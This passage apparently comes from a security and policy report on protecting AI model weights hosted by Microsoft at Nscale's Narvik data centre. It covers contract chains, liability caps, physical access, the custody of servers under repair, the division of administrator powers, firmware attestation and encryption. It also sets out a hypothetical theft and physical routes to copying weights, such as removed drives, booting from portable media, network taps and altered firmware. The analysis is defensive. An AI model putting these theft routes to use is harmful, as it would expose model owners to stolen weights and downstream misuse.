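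Microsoft's lawyers could avoid this argument by naming model weights in the Nscale contract and attaching duties to the machines that hold them. The contract is worth $6.2 billion, so they probably negotiated a special security schedule instead of relying on general supplier rules. But the main text of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI never mentions weights by name, even though OpenAI's business depends on them. They fall under a general definition of customer data that includes any file stored in OpenAI's environment.

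### From the model owner to the subcontractor

Suppose Microsoft serves an OpenAI model at Narvik. OpenAI has a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft has one with Nscale, and Nscale has contracts with the companies that help it run the campus, including the facilities company it set up with Nordkraft. The makers of the servers and cooling equipment may also send their own repair staff. OpenAI would normally have no contract with Nscale or anyone below it, so each company has to pass OpenAI's requirements on to the next.

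In Texas, the chain is longer because Nscale is itself a tenant. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site via Lease* (2025) describes a ten-year lease under which Ionic Digital houses the Nscale machines meant for Microsoft. The people who control entry to the site may therefore work for a company that has no contract with Microsoft. No similar arrangement has come to light at Narvik, where Nscale says it manages the campus alone.

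Requirements can weaken as they pass from one contract to the next. To prevent this, Meta's contract requires CoreWeave to ensure that every subcontractor expressly accepts the obligations that apply to it. OpenAI relies more on CoreWeave, which is responsible for its subcontractors' actions as if they were its own. This gives OpenAI one company to pursue if something goes wrong, but it doesn't ensure that a subcontractor's technicians know the security standards.

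OpenAI also has no veto over subcontractors that CoreWeave controls through a majority stake. If Nscale's contract with Microsoft had the same term, Microsoft might have no right to approve the Nordkraft venture as long as Nscale owned more than half of it, even if people from another company ran it.

### A hypothetical theft

Suppose a technician from the facilities company at Narvik lets an accomplice reach a running server, and the accomplice copies an OpenAI model onto a portable drive. Suppose also that Nscale's contract with Microsoft has the same terms as CoreWeave's with OpenAI, so that Nscale has CoreWeave's duties and Microsoft has OpenAI's rights. The real contract may well be different.

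The facilities company would first have to notice the intrusion and tell Nscale. Nscale would then have to notify Microsoft in writing without undue delay, preserve the evidence and help with the investigation. Under these terms, an intruder in a subcontractor's building would trigger the notice if the building was associated with the customer's confidential information, even before anyone knew whether the weights had been taken. Microsoft would then have to tell OpenAI within whatever time their own contract allows.

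Each company's deadline for reporting an incident runs from when that company learns of it. CoreWeave removed its own deadline from the public copy of the contract, but OpenAI has at most 72 hours to report an incident to CoreWeave. If each of the three notices at Narvik took 72 hours, OpenAI would learn of an incident nine days after the facilities company did. A thief could send half a terabyte over a 10-megabit-per-second connection in less than five days. Microsoft could shorten the delay by requiring Nscale and the facilities company to notify it at the same time.

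Nscale might not be free to warn OpenAI directly. Meta's contract with CoreWeave bars CoreWeave from telling any third party about an incident without Meta's approval, unless the law requires it. Customers have good reason to want this, because a landlord's early statement may be wrong and can cause panic. But if Microsoft had a similar clause in its contract with Nscale, OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to pass the warning on.

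OpenAI's contractual claim would be against Microsoft, Microsoft's against Nscale, and Nscale's against the facilities company. OpenAI could also sue the thief. Whether it could sue Nscale without a contract would depend on the general law, and probably on how much Nscale had to do with the theft.

How much Nscale owed Microsoft would depend on which promise it had broken. If Nscale had only failed to meet the security standards, the separate liability cap would apply, and Microsoft could pass on OpenAI's claim up to that cap but could not recover its own lost revenue. If a court found that Nscale had breached its duty of confidentiality, neither the cap nor the bar on recovering lost revenue would apply.

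The two sides would therefore dispute whether the weights were confidential information that Nscale had a duty to protect. Nscale could say that Microsoft never disclosed the weights to it and only ran them on a rented machine. Microsoft could point out that the contract with OpenAI provides for damages when a breach of confidentiality exposes customer data, which would make little sense if customer data could never be confidential information. Microsoft seems to have the better argument, though the wording leaves room for doubt.

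Microsoft would have another way to avoid the cap in this example, because the OpenAI contract lifts it for wilful misconduct or gross negligence, including a subcontractor's. A technician who helps a thief is acting wilfully, but the facilities company could argue that the technician acted against its interests and that the misconduct was therefore not its own.

The tenant's position would be much worse on Meta's terms. The contract with Meta treats customer data as confidential but does not treat a breach of the privacy or security sections as a breach of confidentiality, so the liability cap would probably apply. CoreWeave made no visible exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct either, although it removed a passage from the same clause. New York law governs both contracts, and its courts generally refuse to let a company use a cap to escape liability for gross negligence or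 deliberate wrongdoing.

### Why the cap may be far too low

Commercial contracts often cap liability at about a year's fees, though neither CoreWeave contract shows whether it does. For illustration, Microsoft's original Narvik agreement comes to $1.24 billion a year. If the stolen weights were worth $10 billion to OpenAI, a cap of one year's fees would cover about 12% of their value. The cap would limit total claims under the contract, so Microsoft could not claim another $1.24 billion for a second theft.

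The gap arises because the rent reflects the cost of chips, buildings and electricity, so Microsoft could load a more valuable model onto the same rack without paying Nscale any more. Nscale would be reluctant to insure a model whose value it doesn't know or control, especially when Microsoft's own mistakes could expose the model. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, when both sides are at fault for a third party's claim, each compensates the other only for the share it caused.

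Nscale might also struggle to pay. Rijo reported that it had revenue of $140.6 million and a net loss of about $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026. A payment of $1.24 billion would be almost nine times that revenue. Insurance might cover part of it, but even an unlimited promise would be worth only what Nscale and its insurers could pay.

The contracts would not cover some of the harm. If an intelligence agency stole the weights and ran them in secret, OpenAI might never lose a customer and would then have little lost revenue to prove. If a criminal group used the model for cyberattacks, most of the victims would have no contract with any of these companies. Nscale's liability for a theft could therefore be much smaller than the damage, which would give it less financial reason to prevent one than the danger justifies.

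## Who can enter the halls and handle the machines?

Liability gives Nscale only a limited reason to prevent theft, so Microsoft and the model owners depend heavily on practical barriers, starting with the doors between the public road and the racks. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has published its access rules for Narvik, and Loughton has no working halls.

### From the fence to the rack

A person entering a large data centre usually passes a fence, a building entrance and the door of a data hall. Some halls also have a locked cage or room for a single tenant. The table shows common practice, though a tenant as large as Microsoft can negotiate different arrangements.

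| Boundary | Colocation | Service on the landlord's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fence and gate | Landlord's guards admit people and keep the log | The same |
| Building entrance | Landlord issues badges, including to staff the tenant names | Landlord issues badges, and the tenant's staff usually come as visitors |
| Data hall | Landlord controls the door and keeps the log, unless one tenant has the whole hall | Landlord controls the door and keeps the log |
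| Cage or locked room | Tenant decides who enters and often keeps its own log | Often absent; if there is one, the landlord's repair staff need access |
| Rack | Tenant holds the keys, and the landlord's staff touch machines only on request | Landlord's technicians open racks to install and repair machines |

Microsoft is probably renting Nscale's own machines at Narvik, so the right-hand column is the better match. Under that arrangement, Nscale would hold almost all the records of who went where. If Microsoft suspected an Nscale technician of theft, it would have to investigate using records kept by the technician's employer. Microsoft could reduce this problem by receiving a live copy of the door log or putting its own cameras on the racks. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026), a guide for lawyers, advises the parties to a data centre lease to settle security and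 the tenant's privacy in the lease.

### Who works at Narvik

At least two employers will share the work. Nscale (2026) announced Nordscale Operations, its facilities venture with Nordkraft, in July. Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary owns 51% of the venture. If Microsoft's contract resembles OpenAI's with CoreWeave, that stake is large enough to deny Microsoft a veto over the company. Nordscale was recruiting mechanical, safety and personnel staff, and planned to use contractors for cleaning, catering, snow removal, maintenance and specialist technical work.

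Nscale is hiring the engineers who will work closest to the servers. Its advertisement on Norway's public job site, *Infrastructure Operations Engineers*, offered 12 permanent posts at Narvik. The engineers would work shifts on site, manage installations and upgrades, and look after power, cooling and network connections. Applicants needed expertise in server administration. Nscale last changed the advertisement 11 days after announcing Nordscale, so it apparently meant to keep doing this work itself. However, Nscale's and Nordscale's duties overlap, since both deal with the equipment that keeps the servers running.

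Twelve engineers each working 35 hours a week would put an average of 2.5 on site at any time, before allowing for holidays and illness. Nscale may well hire more before the site opens.

Who will employ the guards at Narvik is unknown. At Glomfjord, its other Norwegian site, Nscale advertised for a site security manager to run day-to-day physical security. *Facilities Manager*, another Glomfjord advertisement, listed security among the manager's duties, along with supervising staff and outside suppliers. Nscale may do the same at Narvik or give the job to Nordscale.

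Contractors will also come in to service the electrical and cooling equipment. Nscale's *Electrical Technician*, also for Glomfjord, describes a job that includes supervising specialist contractors and working with outside high-voltage experts. A cooling contractor may have to work beside the servers, because coolant pipes run into the racks.

Engineers from Nvidia may visit to deal with faults in the chips or the links between them. Dell's engineers would have a reason to come if Dell supplied the servers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nscale planned to use Dell hardware in some of its clusters, but did not name Narvik. Builders will also be on the campus until some time in 2027, according to the timetable Fenstad reported. If Nscale opens the first hall before the others are finished, it will have to keep the builders away from running machines.

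Microsoft would also have reasons to send people, for example to inspect new capacity or install network equipment. In November 2025 the head of Microsoft Norway said the company was recruiting from the regional university, but did not say the recruits would work at the data centre (Eidum, 2025, *UiT and Aker Nscale to collaborate on major AI initiative*).

### Microsoft's rules for its own sites

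Microsoft publishes fairly detailed rules for what it calls "Microsoft datacenters". Guards and cameras monitor the gate. Inside the building, people must pass a biometric check and provide a second form of identification. They go through full-body metal detection when entering and leaving the server floor, and may take in only approved devices. Cameras cover the front and back of every rack.

Employees and contractors need a business reason for access. Their access expires after a set time, and managers review the access list every quarter. Visitors need advance approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Their badges open no doors, and an escort stays with them and reviews what they do. The system logs entries and exits, and Microsoft keeps camera recordings for at least 90 days unless local law provides otherwise.

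Microsoft also divides maintenance between two teams. One looks after power, cooling and the building, and the other services the computers. At Narvik, Nordscale may do roughly the first job and Nscale the second, which would leave Microsoft with neither.

### Do those rules cover a rented hall?

Microsoft's public statements do not make clear who can enter the halls and handle the machines. Microsoft says in one description that Azure runs in data centres it manages and operates, and in another that Azure's network also includes data centres managed by third parties. It describes its layers of physical protection as belonging to "Datacenters managed by Microsoft". Nscale says that it alone manages the Narvik campus, so on a literal reading these protections do not extend there.

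SymphonyAI, a software company, has published a description of Azure that it seems to have copied from Microsoft. The description gives a stricter rule for rented buildings, where the hosting provider's staff cannot sign in to Azure systems or enter Azure's room and cages. This rule works well under colocation, because Microsoft can service the machines itself, but it would be hard to follow at Narvik if Nscale owns and repairs the servers. Microsoft would then have to send its own staff to do the repairs or make an exception for Nscale's technicians. The engineering jobs that Nscale has advertised make an exception more likely.

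Audits provide little help so far. An audit report Microsoft issued for the year to September 2024 covers Azure regions in Norway and the United Kingdom and describes the data centres as operated by Microsoft staff, but it predates both deals with Nscale. A newer report might include Narvik, but customers could have trouble telling because the report lists Azure regions rather than individual buildings.

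The published rules therefore do not show how Nscale must guard Narvik. Microsoft has probably written some of them into the contract, because it plans to offer the site as part of its European cloud, and Azure customers expect audited security. The contract could still leave out expensive measures such as metal detection or a camera on every rack.

### When a server tray fails

Repair is the most ordinary reason to handle a machine that has held weights. Suppose Microsoft rents bare servers from Nscale and one tray in a GB300 rack fails. The rack's 72 chips sit in 18 trays of four. The four chips in a tray have about 1.15 terabytes of memory in total, so one tray could hold a full copy of the half-terabyte model from the earlier example.

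The repair might go like this, although Microsoft and Nscale have not published their procedure.

| Step | Who has custody | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's software moves work to other machines | Nscale has the hardware; Microsoft controls the software | Weights remain on the tray |
| Microsoft erases the drives or deletes their encryption keys | Unchanged | A dead tray cannot carry out the command |
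| A technician cuts the power and takes out the tray | Nscale | Someone tampers with the tray or a neighbouring one |
| The technician removes the drives and checks their serial numbers | Nscale | A drive goes missing |
| Staff or a contractor destroy the drives on site | Nscale or the contractor | Someone records a drive as destroyed and keeps it |
| The rest of the tray goes back to its maker | The carrier, then the maker | A part that still holds data leaves with it |
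| A repaired or new tray arrives | The maker, the carrier, then Nscale | It contains an altered part |

The main danger is a solid-state drive, which keeps its contents without power and may hold the copy of the weights saved for quick restarts. Server memory and chip memory should be empty by the time the tray reaches a workshop. Some network cards have permanent storage, which is unlikely to hold a whole model but may contain passwords or keys. The small chips that store a server's start-up software also keep their contents and could carry malicious code into the next machine.

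For its own sites, Microsoft lists the devices it considers able to hold data, including hard drives, solid-state drives, several kinds of add-in card and a type of memory module that keeps its data when it loses power. Its staff destroy failed devices on the data centre campus. If storage media have to leave the secure area, two members of the operations team must supervise them. Goods travel in locked containers with tamper-proof seals, and the recipient checks the contents against an inventory.

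Manufacturers may want failed parts back. Dell says that it wipes returned drives for reuse or disables them for recycling, and that neither it nor its suppliers look at customers' data. This may be enough for an office laptop, but a carrier and a repair firm would handle a drive holding secret model weights before anyone wiped it, so the model owner would be safer if the drive never left Narvik.

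Nscale may have a financial reason to send the drive back, because destroying it could mean giving up a warranty replacement. Dell sells a service that lets customers keep their failed drives. Microsoft could require Nscale to buy such a service or could pay for the drives itself.

Microsoft's rules for subprocessors might also apply. *Understand subprocessor offboarding* requires companies that process customer data on Microsoft's behalf to shred or burn digital media when the data has to be destroyed. Nscale could raise the same objection to this rule as to the general supplier rules.

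These repairs could be frequent. At four chips to a tray, Microsoft's 30,000 Rubin chips would fill 7,500 trays. If Nscale had to remove 5% of the trays each year, an assumed rate, that would be about one a day. Technicians would soon treat the procedure as routine, and a false repair ticket would be easy to miss among hundreds of real ones.

### What someone can do without a password

A technician with no account on a server can still steal its drive. If the settings allow it, the technician can also start the machine from a portable drive and read its disks. A device on a network cable can copy the traffic, which may include a model's weights while the model is loading. An altered part can give an accomplice access months later. Reading memory from a running machine takes more skill, and the main protection against it is encryption inside the processor and chips.

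A thief with a portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second could copy the half-terabyte model in a little over eight minutes, much less time than many repairs take. The thief would first have to get the server to release the weights in readable form.

Microsoft bars anyone inside its data centres from logging in to the systems behind Microsoft 365, its office software. With a similar separation at Narvik, the people who could touch a server would have no accounts on it, and the administrators with accounts would stay out of the hall. Many thefts would then need two people, but the physical methods above would not, because they don't depend on an account.

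### How far the precautions help

Background checks can exclude people with a relevant criminal record or a false identity. They are much less useful against someone with a clean record whom a foreign agency recruits later. Nscale would also need to check Nordscale's staff and any contractor who works near the racks.

Metal detectors make it harder to carry a drive in or out, but they might miss a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold two terabytes and contains very little metal. Approved tools create another gap, since an engineer may have good reason to connect a diagnostic laptop to a server. Microsoft also lets visitors take phones into its server rooms for emergency calls and notes. It forbids them to plug the phones into equipment but relies on the escort to enforce that.

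Cameras deter people who expect someone to check the footage, and they help investigators afterwards. They cannot show what a laptop is copying, and an illicit repair may look the same as a real one. If Nscale kept recordings for only 90 days, the footage could be gone before anyone learned of a theft. Tamper-evident seals show afterwards that someone has opened a server. A broken seal is a clear warning if nobody was due to work on the server, but a technician with a genuine repair ticket is supposed to break it. Somebody therefore has to record each new seal's number and compare it with the last one.

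A two-person rule is stronger because a thief must recruit or deceive the second person. That person must know the work well enough to notice something wrong, which a guard or a cleaner's escort might not. With only two or three engineers on a shift, one supervised repair could occupy nearly all of them, and a manager facing several failures at once would be tempted to let them work alone. The engineers would also be close colleagues. Microsoft could make the rule more reliable by supplying the second person itself, but it has not announced any permanent staff for the site.

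## Who has administrator rights over the servers and the network?

An administrator of the servers at Narvik may work entirely from outside Norway. Administrator rights cover at least eight separate powers, from turning off the coolant pumps to running the program that loads the weights, and several companies may hold them. Some of these powers belong to the management plane, which is separate from the customer's own work and consists of the controllers, networks and software that staff use to start, update, monitor and repair servers.

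Each layer of a computer relies on the layers beneath it. An application relies on the operating system, which relies on the low-level software that started it. A company that controls a low layer can therefore often gain control of the higher ones. Gaining control of a low layer from a higher one is supposed to be much harder.

### What each power allows

Whoever runs the electrical and cooling controls can cut power to a hall or let it heat up until the chips shut themselves down. They can also see how much electricity each rack draws. This shows how busy the machines are and may show what they are doing, because large training runs tend to make thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together. It doesn't expose the weights. At Narvik, the facilities company Nordscale runs these controls. Nordkraft, its minority owner, also owns and operates the regional power grid, according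 to Nscale.

Each server has a management controller, a small computer on its circuit board that has its own processor and network connection and works even when the server is off. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the server, watch its screen, read its fault records and choose which disk it starts from. The controller isn't meant to read the server's memory, but someone who uses it to start the server from a disk of their choice can run software on the server without the tenant's password. The restart clears the weights from memory, so that person would still have to get the key service to release the key to the weights again.

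Each of the roughly 7,500 trays that would hold Microsoft's Rubin chips has at least one controller. If the racks follow the GB300 layout, another 3,750 trays hold switches, which also have controllers. Nobody can manage 11,000 controllers one by one, so Nscale will need central software with accounts that work on all of them. An attacker who stole such an account could restart machines across the campus.

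Firmware is the low-level software stored in a server's parts, including the main board, the management controller, the AI chips, the network cards and the drives. It runs before the operating system and can hide changes from it. Manufacturers sign their firmware so that the hardware can reject altered copies. Someone with the right to install updates may still be able to reinstall an old, genuine version with a known flaw, unless the hardware also blocks downgrades.

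In 2019 researchers at the security company Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, changed one bit of the management controller's firmware, returned the server and rented it again. IBM had removed a user account they had added, but the altered firmware was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the firmware between customers. Previous customers should be less of a risk to Microsoft at Narvik, because it has agreed to take new machines for years at a time. But a tray that came back from repair or from another Nscale site could still have altered firmware.

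The servers at an AI site are connected to several networks. Nvidia's NVLink joins the chips within a rack so closely that they can work almost as one machine. A second network links the racks, a third usually connects them to storage and the outside world, and a fourth connects the management controllers. Whoever administers the switches decides which machines can communicate and can usually copy traffic to another port. If the weights cross a network unencrypted, the administrator can record them. A mistake in the NVLink settings could also connect chips assigned to different customers, though this matters less if Microsoft has whole racks to itself.

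Control of the switches at the edge of the site is particularly important because a cap on outgoing traffic would go there. If either Nscale or Microsoft runs them alone, a thief on that company's network staff could lift the cap. If traffic had to pass through two caps, one run by each company, the thief would need an accomplice at the other company. This arrangement would cost little compared with the chips, but engineers at both companies would have to agree before either cap could be raised for a legitimate reason.

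A storage administrator can copy, delete or replace files. Even without the key to an encrypted model, the administrator could delete the file or replace it with an older version, which might lack a recent safety fix. The software that loads the model should therefore check that the file is the right version.

The host operating system runs directly on the server and allocates its memory and processors. On ordinary hardware, its administrator can read the decrypted weights from memory. Apart from the application itself, this is the most direct way for an administrator to reach the weights, and it is the main reason it matters whether Microsoft rents bare metal or a managed service.

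A scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes in AI clusters, decides which jobs run on which servers. The scheduler's administrator can see who is running what, and can normally start their own job on any server. Depending on the settings, that job may be able to open the same files and request the same keys as the real service. Control of the scheduler can therefore amount to control of the operating system.

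The application that loads a model's weights has legitimate access to them. Its administrator can often read users' questions and the model's answers as well. The model's owner may keep control of this application even in another company's cloud, as Anthropic does when it runs inference for Claude on Azure.

### How tenancy divides the powers

The table shows the usual arrangement. Large customers can negotiate exceptions, and the bare-metal column varies most.

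| Power | Colocation | Bare metal | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| Management controllers | Tenant | Landlord, sometimes with limited access for the tenant | Landlord |
| Firmware | Tenant | Landlord, at times agreed with the tenant | Landlord |
| Switches and chip-to-chip links | Tenant | Usually landlord, though the tenant may run part of the network | Landlord |
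| Storage | Tenant | Tenant controls the servers' own drives; either may run shared storage | Landlord runs it; tenant sets permissions |
| Host operating system | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord |
| Scheduler | Tenant | Tenant | Landlord runs it; tenant submits jobs |
| Application that loads the weights | Tenant or model owner | Tenant or model owner | Usually tenant, but landlord if it sells finished AI answers |

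Nscale sells services that fit both the second and third columns. Its profile on Swapcard, an events platform, lists bare-metal servers, virtual machines, Kubernetes, Slurm scheduling and inference. In September 2025, SiliconANGLE wrote that the bare-metal clusters come without Kubernetes and are for customers with more advanced requirements, a description that fits Microsoft better than almost any other customer.

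How well Nscale separates its own administrators from its customers' machines is harder to judge. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a ranking by Nanos, Nishball and Patel of companies that rent out AI chips, listed Nscale as "unavailable" after they tried and failed to get access to its chips, both directly and through an advertised partner. A company that has sold most of its capacity to a few large customers may have none to spare for reviewers, so this isn't evidence of poor security. But it leaves Nscale's own descriptions as the main public evidence.

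### Does Microsoft install Azure on rented machines?

Microsoft has not publicly explained what software it installs on servers rented from neoclouds. Its executives have mostly talked about why it rents them. The American Bazaar reported that Scott Guthrie, who leads Microsoft's cloud business, said the company was in "land-grab mode" and did not want to run short of capacity. Nscale has said in its announcements that the Loughton chips would "power" Azure services, which leaves open whether Azure's own software would run on each server.

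Who has administrator rights may depend on what Microsoft wants to sell. If it rents virtual machines to the public, it has to isolate thousands of customers from one another on shared equipment, and it would want its usual host software for that. If it only serves AI models, customers send questions and receive answers but never get an account on the server, so Microsoft could run a simpler system of its own and still call the result an Azure service.

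Microsoft could also use rented machines for its own staff. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft inks $33 billion in deals with 'neoclouds' like Nebius, CoreWeave* reported that more than 100,000 GB300 chips rented from Nebius, another neocloud, were for Microsoft's internal teams, which would free Microsoft's own data centres for paying customers. But Microsoft has described Narvik as capacity for customers in Europe. It would probably install its own software in either case, because it would have little reason to give a landlord's administrators access to its researchers' unreleased models.

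Microsoft's custom security hardware is less likely to be in Nscale's servers. Microsoft designs some of the parts in its own servers, including Azure Boost, which moves network and storage work from the main processor to a separate card, and the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that protects encryption keys. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would fit the HSM to every new server in its data centres from 2025, but that commitment does not clearly cover servers that Nscale buys and owns.

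Microsoft could have asked Nscale to order servers with these parts. The October 2025 deal for about 200,000 chips was large enough to justify a special design. Nscale said it was working on the deal with Dell, but neither company mentioned Microsoft's hardware. A standard Nvidia system is also quicker to buy and install, and Microsoft was renting to save time. If the servers lack Microsoft's parts, Microsoft can protect the keys with a service in one of its own buildings and use whatever security features Nvidia and Dell provide. It would then depend more on equipment that Nscale's staff configure.

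Microsoft would also find it hard to add the parts later. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that Microsoft has been shutting down AI capacity rented from Oracle after declining to renew the contract. People familiar with the matter said the machines, which used older Nvidia chips, no longer met Microsoft's specifications, though they did not say that security was the problem. The episode suggests that a tenant whose needs change may find it easier to leave than to have the landlord rebuild the machines. Any security hardware Microsoft wants at Narvik should therefore be in the first order.

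SemiAnalysis, a research company that tracks data centres, treats building, leasing and renting from neoclouds as separate ways for Microsoft to add capacity. Where Microsoft leases a building and fills it with its own machines, it can choose the servers and fit the same security parts as in a data centre it built. An auditor's finding about Azure's standard hardware might therefore apply to a leased building but not to Narvik.

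### What IREN supplies to Microsoft

IREN's contract for Childress, Texas, is the closest public comparison, because it also covers GB300 chips for Microsoft. IREN (2025) described it as a contract for "GPU cloud services" that gives Microsoft access to the chips. IREN agreed to buy the chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion, or 60% of the $9.7 billion contract value. The price covers servers, cabling, software, licences, installation and InfiniBand, a type of fast network often used to link racks.

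The purchase shows that the landlord owns the network between the racks as well as the servers. The owner would normally administer the switches and management controllers, since it has to keep them working. The purpose of the software on the list is less clear, but it may be for managing the hardware. IREN would need such software even if Microsoft installed its own operating system on every server.

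Both companies described IREN's role broadly. Microsoft's Tinter praised IREN's expertise in running an integrated AI cloud "from data centers to GPU stack". IREN's co-chief executive, Daniel Roberts, told investors that the company controlled everything from the substation "all the way down to the GPU", according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript*. Taken literally, Roberts's description includes the hardware but not the software that runs on it, which would fit bare metal. But Roberts was promoting the company to investors, and Tinter's word "stack" often includes software. "AI cloud" could equally describe bare metal or a managed service.

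The prices suggest that Microsoft is buying much the same thing from IREN and Nscale. IREN expects about $1.94 billion a year from 200 megawatts, according to AllMind's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, which works out at $9.7 million per megawatt. Nscale's original Narvik agreement comes to roughly $11 million per megawatt a year if its 52,000 chips need 113 megawatts. These figures support the view that Nscale's price includes the chips. They can't show who runs the operating system, because the chips make up so much of the price that a charge for administration would be hard to detect.

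IREN has already delivered some of its capacity, so Microsoft may have settled in practice at Childress some of the questions that are still open at Narvik. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reported in August that IREN had handed over the first 50 megawatts, which had earned a quality mark from Nvidia after testing. The mark suggests that the equipment is good, but it doesn't show which company is the administrator, since a cluster could perform equally well under either.

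### A firmware update at Narvik

Suppose Dell supplies the servers at Narvik and finds a serious flaw in their management controllers. It writes and signs a fix, then sends it to its customers. Nscale is the customer because it owns the machines, so Microsoft may hear about the fix from Nscale or from Dell's public notice.

Nscale would first test the update on a few trays. It would then need Microsoft's agreement to install it widely, because the work interrupts the service. CoreWeave's bare-metal contract with OpenAI similarly makes agreed maintenance one of the few grounds for suspending service. Nscale therefore decides which updates to install, but Microsoft has considerable influence over when they are installed.

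Nscale and Microsoft may disagree about when to fix a security flaw. Nscale wants to fix it quickly, since it could be blamed for a break-in. Microsoft also wants it fixed, but may not want to take machines away from customers during a busy week. The contract should specify who decides, and set a shorter deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

On the day of the firmware update, Microsoft moves its work off a group of trays and withdraws their access to encryption keys. Nscale sends the update over the management network, and each controller checks Dell's signature before accepting it. As the trays restart, a security chip on each one records a digital fingerprint of the firmware that has loaded. Microsoft requests a signed report of those fingerprints from each tray, a check called attestation, and compares them with the values it expects from Dell. If they match, Microsoft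 lets the tray request keys again. Otherwise, the tray stays out of service and does not receive the weights.

Microsoft can check Nscale's work without relying on Nscale's records, but only if it gets the expected values from Dell by a route that Nscale doesn't control. The rule that withholds the keys must also run on Microsoft's own systems, because an Nscale administrator could switch off a rule on the rented servers.

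If Nscale updated 75 of the 7,500 trays at a time and each group took an hour, the changeover would take just over four days. Until it ended, Microsoft would have to accept both the old and new fingerprints or leave much of the site idle. While it accepted both, an attacker could keep a few trays on the flawed version and they would still pass the check. Microsoft should therefore set a date after which it rejects the old version, and keep to it even if a few hundred trays fail to update.

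The check also has gaps. A matching fingerprint shows that the firmware is the version Dell released, but that version could still be unsafe. Some parts, such as power supplies and cheaper network equipment, may not report a fingerprint. If someone steals Dell's signing key, the hardware will accept malicious firmware as genuine, though Microsoft would still notice a fingerprint that Dell had never published.

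Microsoft would also rely on manufacturers that have invested in Nscale. Nvidia and Dell took part in Nscale's September 2025 funding round, as SiliconANGLE reported, and Nvidia will be the only holder of a class of non-voting shares after the planned listing, according to Rijo. Neither manufacturer seems likely to risk its reputation by signing bad firmware to help Nscale. Their stakes would matter more if Microsoft needed a neutral expert to decide whether a hardware fault or a mistake by Nscale caused a breach.

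### The likely division at Narvik

With Microsoft gone from Loughton, the division only has to be worked out for Narvik. The table assumes that Microsoft rents bare metal there.

| Power | Likely holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Nordscale, on Nscale's behalf | Documented by Nscale |
| Management controllers | Nscale | Inferred from its probable ownership of the servers and its job advertisements |
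| Firmware | Nscale installs it; Microsoft agrees the timing | Inferred from ownership and CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI |
| Links within and between racks | Nscale | Inferred from ownership and IREN's purchases |
| Connection to the outside world | Shared | Weakly inferred from Microsoft's need to connect the site to Azure |
| Storage | Microsoft | Inferred from bare metal |
| Host operating system | Microsoft, or OpenAI for its own capacity | Inferred from bare metal |
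| Scheduler | Microsoft, or OpenAI for its own capacity | Inferred from bare metal |
| Application that loads the weights | Microsoft or the model owner | Inferred from how Azure offers models elsewhere |

Only the first row is documented for this site. The rows on controllers, firmware and links between chips are fairly safe inferences, because Nscale could hardly maintain the machines without those powers. The storage, operating system and scheduler rows assume that Microsoft rents bare-metal servers. If it has bought a managed service instead, Nscale would have more control over all three, and some of its administrators could probably read the weights from memory without physical access to a machine.

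Even on bare metal, Nscale would keep an indirect route to the weights. Its administrators would have no account on Microsoft's operating system, but they could use the servers' controllers to restart a server, change what it loads or install different firmware. Microsoft can make this harder by requiring both companies to approve each use of the controllers and by sending a live record of every command to a system Nscale cannot edit. Withholding the keys from any server that fails its checks is a stronger protection, because it still works when someone ignores the approval rule.

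Microsoft could have less control than the table suggests if OpenAI uses the site. Nanos and colleagues distinguish the wholesale bare metal that Azure provides to its largest tenants, such as OpenAI, from the managed service that other customers get. If OpenAI took Narvik capacity as wholesale bare metal, its own administrators would probably run the operating system, the scheduler and the application. Nscale would run most of the layers below. Microsoft would hold the contracts with both companies but might administer little more than the connection to Azure, so OpenAI would have to make many of the checks on Nscale's firmware itself, without a contract that obliges Nscale to answer its questions.

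## Can encryption keep the weights from the landlord?

Encryption now largely allows a model owner to avoid sending readable weights into Nscale's building, even if it has no contract with Nscale. On the newest hardware, Nscale's administrators could run the machines, update them and switch them off without being able to see the model through their accounts. The protection is weaker against a skilled technician who has time alone with an open server.

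### Three kinds of encryption

Encryption in storage protects the weights on a drive, and encryption in transit protects them while they cross a network. Companies have used both for years, and Microsoft would almost certainly use both at Narvik.

Encryption no longer protects the weights once a working server has decrypted them into memory. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes the same problem for customers' questions, which are held in memory as plain text while a model processes them.

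Encryption during processing, which engineers call confidential computing, closes much of this gap. The main processor sets up a protected area of memory that the machine's other software cannot read, and encrypts its contents before they leave the processor. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an Nvidia white paper, the AI chip instead holds readable weights in its own memory, but blocks outside access to that memory and encrypts everything that enters or leaves.

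### From signed report to key

An administrator could switch this protection off, or pass off an ordinary server as a protected one. The owner of the weights therefore needs proof before it releases the key. Attestation, the signed report from the firmware example, provides it. If Microsoft wanted to load a model onto a tray at Narvik, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The tray starts up. Each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it, and the hardware records a fingerprint of each.
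2. Microsoft's key service sends the tray a random number. The main processor and the AI chips include it in their reports and sign them, so nobody can present an old report as a new one. Nvidia builds a signing key into each AI chip at the factory, and no software can read it.
3. A checking service confirms the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the values that the manufacturers publish.
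4. If everything matches, the key service sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected area on that tray can open.
5. The tray fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the protected area and starts answering customers.
6. When the tray restarts, it loses the key and has to go through the checks again.

The checks usually happen only at start-up, so they don't delay individual answers, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. But a later change could go unnoticed until the next restart unless Microsoft asks for fresh reports.

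This process largely closes the indirect route through the management controllers, because a server restarted with different software would get no key. While the model is running, Nvidia's chips limit the controller to basic health readings and disable a debugging connection, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Nscale could still cut the power, and Nvidia doesn't claim to prevent that.

### Who has to run the key service

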